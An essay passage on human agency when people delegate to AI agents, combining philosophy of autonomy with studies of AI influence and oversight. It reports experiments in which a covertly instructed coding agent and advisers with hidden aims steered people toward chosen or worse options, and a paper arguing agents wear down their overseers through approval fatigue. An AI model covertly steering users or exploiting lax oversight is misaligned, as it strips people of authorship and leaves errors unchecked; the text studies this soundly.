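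It isn't obvious why her second-order desire is any more her own than the tiredness is. Gary Watson objected that someone could be a wanton about second-order desires too, and that adding a third order only raises the same problem again. Frankfurt answers that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. But a person can be decisive without having a good reason to stop at that desire.

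*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face but see nothing good in doing so. His desire gives him no reason to do it, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh. For Watson, a person acts unfreely when her own desires keep her from doing what she most values. Because values concern what is worth doing rather than one's own desires, his account doesn't need a hierarchy of desires about desires.

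Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, replies that we can also ask for reasons to hold our values, and that without an answer Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values. Another objection is that people can throw themselves into a love affair they judge to be a mistake, and it seems odd to say they don't identify with what they do.

David Velleman thought that the causal theory of action itself was at fault. In his example, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor difference, finds himself answering more and more sharply, and parts from him in anger. He later realises that old grievances had made him want to end the friendship. That desire caused what he did, but he feels that the words came from his resentment and not from him. Velleman concluded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the theory leaves out the agent's own part,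 because a person can disown any of the states it mentions. He looked for a motive that nobody can disown and settled on the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Anyone who asks whether to act on that desire is already looking for reasons, and so is already moved by it.

Alfred Mele replied that a desire can't be the agent, because desires don't deliberate or decide. On his view, the man did take part in the quarrel, though defectively. Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, rejects the search for an agent among the workings of the mind and holds that we should look at the person's place in the world she lives in. Mele's description seems right for Ana's click, since nobody else clicked, but it leaves open what she would have done if she had taken part well.

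Michael Bratman's answer builds on his account of planning. A self-governing policy is a standing commitment about which desires to treat as reasons when deliberating. Ana might have a policy of giving her own convenience no weight in decisions about her father's care. She can also re-examine the policy and change it. Bratman thinks such a policy can represent her own standpoint because it connects what she does this evening with what she did last year and means to do next month. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), which sets out this view, presents people as reflective planners who see their projects as lasting through time.

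Of these accounts, Bratman's leaves the most room for delegation. Ana already follows her policy without thinking about each choice, and she could give the same policy to an assistant to apply. Whether she would still govern herself depends on whether she ever re-examines the policy.

### What depends on other people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that, on accounts like Frankfurt's, how a person acquired the attitudes that count as her own does not affect whether she governs herself. If an AI agent had spent a year nudging Ana to value convenience, and she now endorsed the result wholeheartedly, she would be governing herself by these accounts. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Some say a self-governing person must be able to recognise good reasons and act on them. Others say she must be able to question her attitudes and revise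 them through her own reasoning, which indoctrination can prevent.

A person's agency depends partly on how other people treat her. According to relational accounts of autonomy, she can't form a point of view of her own without some self-respect and some trust in her own judgment, and others can stop her from developing either. In Thomas Hill's example, a deferential wife always puts her husband's wishes first and, on reflection, thinks it right to do so. She passes Frankfurt's test because she has the will she wants, but she fails a relational test if she defers because she thinks her own wishes don't count. Outsiders could use such a theory to justify overruling people's considered choices, so it is safer to use it to criticise how others have treated the wife than to decide for her.

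Amaya argues in *Agential Capacities in Context Workshop*, a 2026 collection of abstracts, that our abilities as agents are imperfect and work reliably only in suitable settings. His argument relies on performance mistakes, in which we do the wrong thing even though our beliefs and desires are in order. Ana may have made such a mistake when she failed to notice the ninth line of the weekly summary. On this view, the firm could have made her a better agent by changing the layout.

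At the same workshop, Juan-Pablo Bermúdez reported studies of how people across the socio-economic spectrum in Colombia pursue their goals. Poorer participants set longer-term goals, which they considered more ambitious, and were less likely to report struggles with self-control. But they were significantly less likely to have a plan. Bermúdez suggests that they had too few opportunities to turn their goals into concrete steps. An AI agent that found such opportunities and planned the steps could give them some of the agency that poverty had taken away.

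In June 2025, researchers from several disciplines met at Marbach Castle in Germany to discuss how to protect the agency of teachers and learners who use AI. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, sorted the ideas into four groups:

- **Human oversight:** people keep meaningful control over what the AI does.
- **Complementarity:** the AI makes up for human weaknesses without replacing human strengths, for example by taking on simple tasks while the teacher makes the complex decisions.
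- **AI competencies:** people learn when to trust, challenge or override the AI.
- **Relational emergence:** agency arises among people, tools and institutions, and does not belong to any one of them alone.

These ideas can conflict. Participants warned that oversight can reduce agency if it becomes excessive monitoring or rigid rules. They debated whether every gain in efficiency reduces human reflection. If an AI writes the feedback on an essay, the teacher can spend the time helping the student use it, so automation with no oversight might increase agency overall. Parents might lose some agency if the AI takes over helping with homework. Viberg and colleagues define human agency as the capacity to act intentionally, make informed choices, exert meaningful control and influence events. A student could easily gain one of these abilities while losing another.

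### Six things that can come apart

People use "human agency" to mean at least six things. In each case below, a person lacks one of them but has the other five.

| What is missing | What it is | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Governing oneself by values one accepts on reflection | A gambler who despises his gambling picks a horse himself, knows the form, could have gone home, wins, and feels himself placing the bet |
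| Authorship | Being the actual source of a decision | A minister who knows her subject signs a policy that her adviser chose. It fits her values, she could have refused it, it works, and she remembers it as her own idea |
| Competence | Being able to do or judge the thing unaided | A driver who has followed satnav for ten years goes where she likes and gets there, but could no longer find the way with a map |
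| Range of options | What one could do if one chose to | A diner orders the soup he wanted and gets it, unaware that the kitchen has run out of everything else |
| Control over outcomes | Being able to bring about what one sets out to | A gardener chooses a tree and plants it well, and a late frost kills it |
| Sense of agency | The experience of being the one who acts | A violinist plays the concert she planned, and plays it well, but feels as if she were watching someone else |

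Common definitions of agency blur these differences. Denise de Ridder, another speaker at the 2026 workshop, defined agency as the subjective feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences. By that definition, the violinist has lost her agency and the minister still has hers, although the violinist did far more of the deciding.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), which examines how the world's largest companies are responding to AI risks, uses a much wider definition. It defines loss of human agency and autonomy as people delegating key decisions to AI systems, or AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. This can leave people feeling disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life, or "cognitively enfeebled". But someone can lose a skill without feeling disempowered, as the driver with the satnav does. Counting delegation as a loss also settles by definition the most disputed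 question, which is whether delegating a decision reduces a person's agency.

### Whether delegation extends agency

People who welcome delegation can point out that choosing whom to rely on is itself a decision. According to the entry on personal autonomy, an agent has to treat her own judgment as authoritative even if she judges only that she should follow someone else's advice. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes delegating to more skilled or knowledgeable people as fundamental to a successful society, because it lets members achieve goals beyond their own abilities.

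Their opponents can accept this about any single decision and still object to the combined effect of many. If Ana hands over her father's care, then her money, her messages and her choice of work, each step may be sensible, but she may have nothing left to do except agree. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of people who keep nominal authority over decisions but lack any "moral connection to the result". The encyclopedia entry compares a person whose motives overpower her to a political leader who holds office without real power. Someone who approves whatever her software proposes could end up in a similar position.

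Governments have long faced this problem, because legislatures set up agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law for rules about when to delegate, what to delegate and how to keep the delegate to its task. A legislature that hands food safety to an agency still governs food safety if it sets the aims, hears complaints and can change the law. Ana could do something similar, but only if she knows enough to tell when the agent is going wrong. Caputo has the same concern about officials who may not understand the decisions of the AI systems they use.

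#### A blind trust

A politician who owns shares can put them in a blind trust, whose trustee buys and sells without telling her what she owns. She gives up authorship of the trades, and she can't correct a bad purchase because she doesn't know about it. Yet the trust extends her self-government, because she set it up to keep her investments from influencing her votes, and she can end it when she leaves office.

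Her ignorance is harmless because it covers only one part of her life. If she had similar trusts for her work, her home and her friendships, and the trustees never told her anything, she would still have chosen the arrangement. But she would have nothing left to apply her values to, and no way to learn that those values needed changing. The case therefore supports both delegation within limits and the opponents' claim that the total amount delegated matters.

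#### A Ulysses contract

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Some psychiatric patients, while well, similarly ask doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, notes that autonomous people can still take on binding obligations after critical reflection. Bratman could add that a patient's earlier policy of accepting treatment represents her own standpoint because it connects her life over time.

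Delegating to software can work this way too. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* reports behavioural experiments in which people delegated their choices in a game to an autonomous agent. Delegation seemed to act as a commitment, because it stopped players from changing course mid-game and reduced the influence of their emotional reactions to what others did.

So a person can govern herself without being able to overrule her agent at every moment, and sometimes the arrangement is valuable because she can't. But Ulysses knew what would tempt him and roughly when the danger would pass. If Ana tells her agent never to let her move her father to a cheaper home, and a year later he asks to move to one near his old friends, the agent would be enforcing a rule she has good reason to drop. Such a contract needs an end date, or some way for her to revise it when she is thinking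 clearly.

#### A perfect steward

Imagine an AI agent that always does exactly what Ana would have wanted. It never errs, so the usual complaints about bad advice and hidden commissions don't apply. One formal measure finds nothing wrong with it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines "agency loss" by comparing what an agent did with what would have been ideal under its mandate, meaning the task and limits that its principal gave it:

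```
agency loss = V(ideal action under the mandate) − V(action the agent took)
```

V is an action's value judged from the mandate's perspective. The steward scores zero every time. But the score measures how much the principal's interests suffer when her agent falls short, not how much she still does or decides, so Ana could lose all her authorship without raising the score.

Frankfurt gives one reason to be uneasy. He writes that a person can feel the lack of a free will even when his will matches his second-order volitions, if he knows that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". Someone built the steward to be reliable, so the match it produces isn't chance, but it isn't Ana's doing either. Her defenders could say that she made the match her doing by choosing the steward, which is plausible at first but less so after twenty years in which she has decided nothing else.

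The steward may also be unable to match "what she would have wanted", because Ana may not yet have a settled preference. She may find out that a garden matters to her father only by walking round one with him. If the steward chose before that visit, it would have to pick among several preferences she might have come to have, and its choice would help decide who she became.

If Ana would have wanted to choose the home herself, a steward that chooses it for her has failed, however good the home is. A perfect steward would hand some decisions back. The hard case is someone who wants the steward to make every decision. Like Frankfurt's willing addict, she has the will she wants and would restore the arrangement if it lapsed, so on his account she accepts it freely. But she has given up authorship, and probably competence too, so her acceptance doesn't mean she has kept everything worth keeping.

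#### A ghostwritten apology

Ana owes her father an apology after his fall. Suppose her agent writes exactly the words she would have written and sends them while she is at work. When he needs a care home, the result is mostly what matters, and he is no worse off if software found it. An apology is different because he wants Ana to recognise what happened and take it seriously. The message says she has done so when she hasn't.

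Help with the wording need not make an apology insincere. Someone who has thought hard about what she did but can't find the words may recognise them in a draft, change a line and mean all of it. People have long used borrowed words in this way when they send condolence cards with printed verses. But she can't delegate the acknowledgement itself, and the same goes for promising and forgiving. Delegation doesn't always extend agency, because a person can perform actions like these only by taking part in them.

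### What people want to hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (November 2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults who had used AI which everyday tasks they would give to an AI agent. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life. Between April and July, each participant judged one randomly chosen scenario from every area, for a total of 2,601 judgments. The main question was how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

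| Area of life | Average |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Across all the judgments, 16.0% were for no automation and 15.0% for complete automation, so most fell in between. Communication had the largest share of people who wanted to hand over the entire task, at 25.3%. This is at most weak evidence against the argument about apologies, because the category is so broad. Someone who wants software to handle routine messages may still want to write to their father themselves.

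Wheeler and colleagues found that trust in the AI best predicted how much automation people wanted. After adjusting for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. People also wanted more if they were willing to let the AI lead, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. Those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less, by 0.08 points for each point of worry. Whether the task affected their long-term wellbeing or identity made no detectable difference. People may therefore hand over tasks that matter to their identity if they trust the system.

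Participants who wanted at least some automation described how they would like the AI to work. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% included a request for help or collaboration, 48.0% included a request for the AI to do the task itself, and 25.6% included both. One person wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". The researchers call this preference "bounded autonomy" and distinguish how much of the work the AI does from who has authority over the result. However, only 8.8% of the answers included an explicit request to keep review, approval or the final decision. The question didn't mention approval, so more people may have wanted it than said so, but the figure is weak evidence that most people would insist on it.

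In a British study, Philipp Thamer ran two experiments on driverless taxis with a representative sample of 2,000 adults. When asked to compare packages of regulations, people ranked having a human operator in the loop above everything else, including substantial safety improvements. But giving passengers more say over how the ride would work didn't make them more willing to take it. They were willing when the level of control matched the one they would have picked. Thamer concludes that they want "a human presence but not a human role".

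These passengers seem to want something close to the perfect steward, with a person in the background. But Thamer ran the experiments ahead of the expected launch of driverless taxis in London, and the American participants were judging hypothetical agents. The Americans were also unusually comfortable with AI, with 61.9% viewing it positively. People who now want an agent to ask before it confirms an appointment may feel differently after it has asked two hundred times.

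## Authorship: who decides when an AI agent does the work

A minister who signs whatever her adviser puts in front of her has the right to decide, but the policy comes from the adviser. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Ana had formal authority over her father's place in the home, because the agent couldn't book anything until she clicked "approve". Whether she also had real authority depends mostly on what she knew.

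In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate look at several projects, some of which would be disastrous. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A boss who finds out picks the project she likes best. A boss who doesn't will accept the subordinate's proposal if he has one, because choosing blindly could be ruinous and his interests overlap with hers at least a little. So the subordinate effectively decides with this probability:

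```
(1 − E) × e
```

Suppose that on one evening Ana has a one-in-ten chance of working out which home is best, while her agent has a nine-in-ten chance. Then the agent decides 81% of the time, even though Ana approves every booking. Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including an overloaded boss, an urgent decision and the subordinate's reputation. Similar conditions applied to Ana, who was tired and choosing while rooms were going fast, with an agent that had usually been right before.

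Giving up real authority has a benefit in their model, because a subordinate shows more initiative when his boss is less likely to overrule him. This doesn't obviously apply to software, since Ana's agent will search just as thoroughly tomorrow if she throws out its whole list today. Letting it decide mainly saves her time.

### Counting decisions

One way to find out who holds real authority is to count the decisions that the user and the agent each make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) did this for about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

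A transcript shows who announced a decision more clearly than where the decision came from. It is therefore weak evidence that people set the direction and the agent does the rest, though that division of labour looks sensible. If Claude argues for one approach and the user types "yes, do that", a reader could credit either of them with the decision. To know whose decision it was, we need to know what the user would have typed if Claude had argued for something else.

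### The coin-flip trial

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom* (October 2026), tested this by choosing at random what the agent would argue for. They gave 50 analysts, all practitioners of causal inference (working out from data what caused what), a task about a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for farms, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service or end it. It was worth extending if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. Each analyst worked with Claude Code for roughly an hour and had to make five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out with both options for each:

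| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare levels, adjusting for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled in the service | The whole membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each produces |
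| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly went against it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of the analysts suspected that anyone had fixed the agent's position in advance.

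On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%, because a coin flip determined which option it favoured. In Herdağdelen and his co-authors' main registered estimate, analysts whose agent favoured a given option were 72 percentage points more likely to choose it than analysts whose agent favoured the other one (p < .001).

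The two figures fit together. Suppose nobody picked an option just to spite the agent. Then about 72% of the decisions depended on the coin and would have gone the other way if it had landed differently. The analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless, and by luck half of those matched the agent's side:

```
72% + (28% ÷ 2) = 86%
```

So 72% is the better measure of how much the agent decided, and 86% overstates it slightly.

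The coin had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. The agent's lean moved it by 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big in about 7% of such trials. That is above the usual 5% cutoff, so the result is inconclusive. A trial of 50 people can easily miss a moderate effect, so this result doesn't show that the agent had no influence.

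The agent could also affect the recommendation through the earlier steps. According to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, each analytical choice could move the estimated benefit by several points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. In an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned in advance, the randomly assigned leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

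KIberblick reports that when the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched in 60% of cases. The switching rate was 53 percentage points higher than when the agent agreed (p < .001), so a general tendency to change their minds does not fully explain the switching. In about three-quarters of the decisions, though, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

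Afterwards, the analysts accurately remembered most of their decisions, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

### How far to trust the numbers

Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan, but only after the first 17 analysts had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result, and it is less effective once data have begun to arrive. The late registration casts little doubt on the 72-point effect, but it matters more for the borderline results, which were inconclusive anyway.

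The hidden instruction is a bigger limitation because most people don't use an agent that someone has told to argue for one side. The trial measures how far such an agent can move an expert, and an ordinary agent might push less. The analysts were also new to farming, the data were synthetic and nobody's livelihood depended on the answer. Someone with ten years' experience of farm accounts might have had firmer views about how to measure productivity.

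An ordinary agent isn't neutral either. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without the instruction, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. In the trial, the coin flips spread the agent's influence evenly, so mistaken leans would tend to cancel out across many analysts, but in normal use they wouldn't. The researchers warn that teams using the same model could reach a false consensus, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). A board that hired five analysts for independent opinions might get the same opinion from all of them and become more confident because they agreed.

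The same article reports that neither experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how much the agent influenced people. It also gives the best evidence in the agent's favour. Serious flaws of method or coding appeared in 6% of analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it, and the median times were 65 and 90 minutes. Only 11 people worked without AI, though, and they chose to, so they may have differed from the others in skill or patience. In another small study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some speed to break the task into parts and check the agent's work.

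### Feeling like the author

The analysts who felt that the recommendation was theirs were reporting something close to a sense of agency. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how much control they felt. But people may say what they think they should have felt, so psychologists have also looked for an indirect measure.

The best-known indirect measure of the sense of agency is intentional binding. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues had people press a key, which sounded a tone a quarter of a second later. The participants watched a fast clock hand and reported where it had been when they pressed the key or heard the tone. They placed the key press about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier than when each happened alone, so the two seemed closer together. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the twitch seemed earlier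 and the tone later. Many researchers therefore took a shorter perceived interval as a sign that someone feels responsible for an effect.

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) cites earlier experiments that applied this measure to machines. In one, from 2012, people supervised a simulated aircraft under different autopilot settings. As the autopilot did more, binding weakened and people rated their control lower. In another, binding was weaker when people spoke a command to a computer than when they pressed a button. From these results, we might expect people who instruct an AI agent to notice that they are making fewer of the decisions.

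There are two reasons to doubt this. First, researchers dispute whether binding has much to do with intention. *Forced Yet Free* (2026), on the tricks magicians use to steer a choice, cites papers arguing that binding comes from seeing one event cause another, whether or not anyone intended it. Second, binding works over fractions of a second, while Ana's agent may take an hour to find a home. For work like that, researchers mostly have to rely on what people tell them.

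People can be influenced and rarely report it. In a 2015 study of card tricks by Jay Olson and colleagues, a magician flipped through a deck and asked people to choose a card. They chose the one he wanted 98% of the time, and only 9% noticed his influence. People did choose the card, in the sense that nobody else named it, but he had shown it for longer than the rest. A ranked list similarly gives the home at the top more exposure.

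Bad AI advice can also escape notice. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate options for a financial or emotional decision before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers were misaligned, with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers raised the odds of people preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times. People noticed some difference between the advisers, but most still trusted the misaligned ones. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% of people called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% for the plain misaligned adviser and 78.9% for a version that also used known persuasion techniques.

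People don't always overestimate their authorship. In experiments on writing with AI, Fiona Draxler and colleagues found that people did not consider themselves the owners of text the AI had produced, though they tended not to credit the AI publicly. The more influence people had over the text, the more it felt like theirs. Someone who has only pressed "generate" can probably tell that she didn't write the sentences. By contrast, the analysts in the Anthropic trial worked for an hour, gave instructions, read results and wrote their own report, which may have made the conclusion feel like theirs.

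Even there, the analysts may have been partly right. They were rating the final recommendation, on which the agent had fairly little direct influence, and nearly half of them did not call it more their own. But they seem to have missed how much the earlier choices had already settled. Analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the rest, so confidence did not show that an analyst had decided independently.

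The 15% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. An analyst asked why she compared changes over time would normally explain why that method suits the data, not who suggested it. She could know that the idea came from the agent and still not mention it. But readers can't tell from her report that she never considered another method. In other work, people deny such influence outright. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted the influence, but the estate agents largely insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

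### Influence and lost agency

The claim that the analysts lost their agency relies on a counterfactual test of authorship, under which a decision is someone's own only if she would have made the same one had her adviser favoured the other option. By this test, about 72% of the analysts' analytical decisions were not their own.

The test is too strict as it stands, because a person who is open to good reasons will sometimes fail it. Suppose a colleague tells Ana that her father gets confused in large buildings, so she picks a small home. If the colleague had described how much her father enjoys company, she might have picked a large one. Her choice depended on what the colleague said, but she heard a relevant fact, saw its importance and acted on it. It would be strange to say she could have been the author of the choice only by ignoring that fact. The analysts who changed sides may have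 done much the same. A person who had a view, heard an argument against it and gave it up has at least compared two options, even though switching looks like the most alarming result.

In 39% of decisions, the analyst took no position and asked for no alternatives, which is harder to defend as open-mindedness. Some of those analysts probably thought the agent's argument was good. But the agent's influence, in the paper's words, lay in "making the case for only one option". An argument for measuring yield per hectare can be sound and still give no reason to prefer that measure to yield per unit of cost. To be persuaded that yield per hectare is the better measure, the analyst would have to know something about the alternative.

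The choice between the two measures may matter even though both were defensible, because one may have suited the cooperative better. Yield per hectare matters most to a cooperative that is short of land, and yield per unit of cost to one that is short of money. An analyst who thought about this cooperative's situation might have had a clear preference. A driver loses nothing important by letting a satnav choose between two equally quick routes to work, but the choice of measure could decide whether the service survived.

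A fairer test is whether the person would have stuck with her decision after hearing the best case for the other side. This test allows for people learning from advisers but doesn't credit them with a choice they never saw. We can't know from the trial how many analysts would pass, because the agent rarely explained why a competent person might disagree with it.

The trial came close to testing whether people would resist advice that conflicted with their own evidence. Herdağdelen and colleagues checked whether the agent's lean led people to recommend a policy that didn't match their own estimate, such as extending the service when they had found that it did too little. The effect was 23 points, but with a p-value of 0.110 it could fairly easily be chance. Sabour and Liu's experiment suggests that many people would not resist, at least in short, hypothetical decisions where the adviser's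 aim is hidden.

#### Would colleagues fail too?

All four of the trial's registered estimates measure the effect of the agent's lean, and none compares an AI adviser with a human one. So we don't know whether a confident colleague would have moved the analysts just as much. A colleague would probably have had at least some of the same effect, since the estate agents followed a number on a listing even with nobody there to argue for it. If so, many ordinary decisions at work would also fail the original counterfactual test, such as those of a junior doctor who takes whichever treatment her consultant suggests.

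Rather than reject the test, it may be better to accept that people author fewer decisions than they think. We already say something like this when the adviser is human. A minister who would have signed the opposite policy if her adviser had drafted it is not the author of her policy. This is often fine. The junior doctor is still learning, and her patients are safer if she follows the consultant, but she shouldn't sign a form saying that she reached an independent opinion.

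Even if the agent is no more persuasive than the consultant, its leanings are harder to detect and correct for in practice. A doctor usually knows that one consultant is quick to operate and another prefers to wait, so she can allow for it. She can also ask the other consultant, who may well disagree. The analysts didn't know that their agent had any leanings. An analyst who asks the same model again in a second window will probably get the same five choices, and may mistake them for a second opinion.

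Ana could apply the fairer test to herself before she clicks, by asking the agent to make the best case for the second home and seeing whether she still wants the first. If she does, the choice is hers in a way it wasn't before, even though the home and the booking are the same. If either case would have convinced her, she has learned that she doesn't yet know what she is looking for, and asking her father will probably help more than another ranking.

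## Skill and the ability to take over

Asking the agent to argue for the second home helps Ana only if she can tell a good argument from a bad one. She may lose that ability if software makes all her comparisons for ten years. She may also have to arrange her father's care herself at short notice if the agent fails.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described how this happens to people who run industrial plants. She noticed that engineers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then count on the same operators to step in when the automation fails.

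Operators who have been monitoring an automated process are out of practice when they have to take over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings above and below the target. Timing deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

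The operator also knows less about what the plant is doing. When people ran plants by hand, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. In an emergency there is no time for that. Operators can't keep up by watching the automation either, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can copy figures without taking them in. Ana read her weekly summary in much the same way.

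Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would never have the experience of running a plant by hand, which early automated plants had relied on. She suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or time on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so the training should teach general strategies. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they hardly ever have to intervene.

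### How agents may wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who supervise them, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can read them, and keeps asking her to approve the next step.
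2. She tires of this and starts using shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passed its tests.
3. She has fewer occasions to look for evidence or work through a problem, so her skills fade. If the task is new to her, she may never develop them.
4. She becomes worse at noticing mistakes and approves more of them.
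5. If developers treat her approvals as a sign of success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely still.

Approval fatigue is easy to recognise in Ana's case. The effect on training is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop only as a potential one. The argument depends mostly on the claim that skills fade, but the paper tends to conflate using an agent with overseeing it. People who let an agent do the work get no practice at doing it, but they do get practice at checking it if they check it properly. Editors who read other people's prose all day don't usually become worse judges of prose. Overseeing an agent probably weakens people's skills mainly when they are already approving its work without checking it.

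Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share the job of preventing this. Software could ask a user to record her own view before it shows her the agent's, which might have helped the analysts who heard Claude's opinion before they had formed one. It could also ask for approval only when a decision needs judgment, and group related actions for review together. Employers could have staff regularly do the task without AI, enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and stop rewarding them for sheer output. They could also plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them.

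Bainbridge opposed adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because she thought operators would stop trusting the system. Her objection is weaker for AI agents, which make enough real mistakes that some distrust is healthy. But Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

People learned how far to trust search engines and may adapt to agents too, but Mitchell and colleagues give two fair reasons not to count on it. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Neither reason shows how much skill people lose.

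### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

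Before they had the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Differences in the patients' age and sex didn't explain the drop.

However, something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had the software, although the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become less careful in general, or the patients or working conditions may have been different. The average number of advanced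 adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway after they stopped using AI. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and the researchers measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the first and last phases were almost the same.

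Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms, and detection without AI did not decline. Improvement with experience could have hidden some loss of skill in both Norway and Japan. Still, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, which is little support for a general claim about experts.

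### Learning with AI help

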